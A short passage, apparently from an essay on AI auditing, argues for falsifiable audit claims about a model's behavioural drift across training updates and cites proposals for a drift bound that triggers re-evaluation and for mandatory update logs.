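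To be useful, this finding should give the size of the change, the explanations that the tests made unlikely, the ones that remain, and the run or record that would separate those. Here, the run would be a few branches trained on April text with the March recipe. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An auditor can make such a claim by writing "April text raises distrust by about 0.5 under the March recipe", which another auditor could test.

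The company can act before it knows the cause. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a drift bound, a limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators tested. Crossing the limit would trigger a new evaluation, whether the change came from the news, the crawler or chance. The initiative also suggests mandatory logs of what a model learns from its updates, which would make it easier to find the cause next time.
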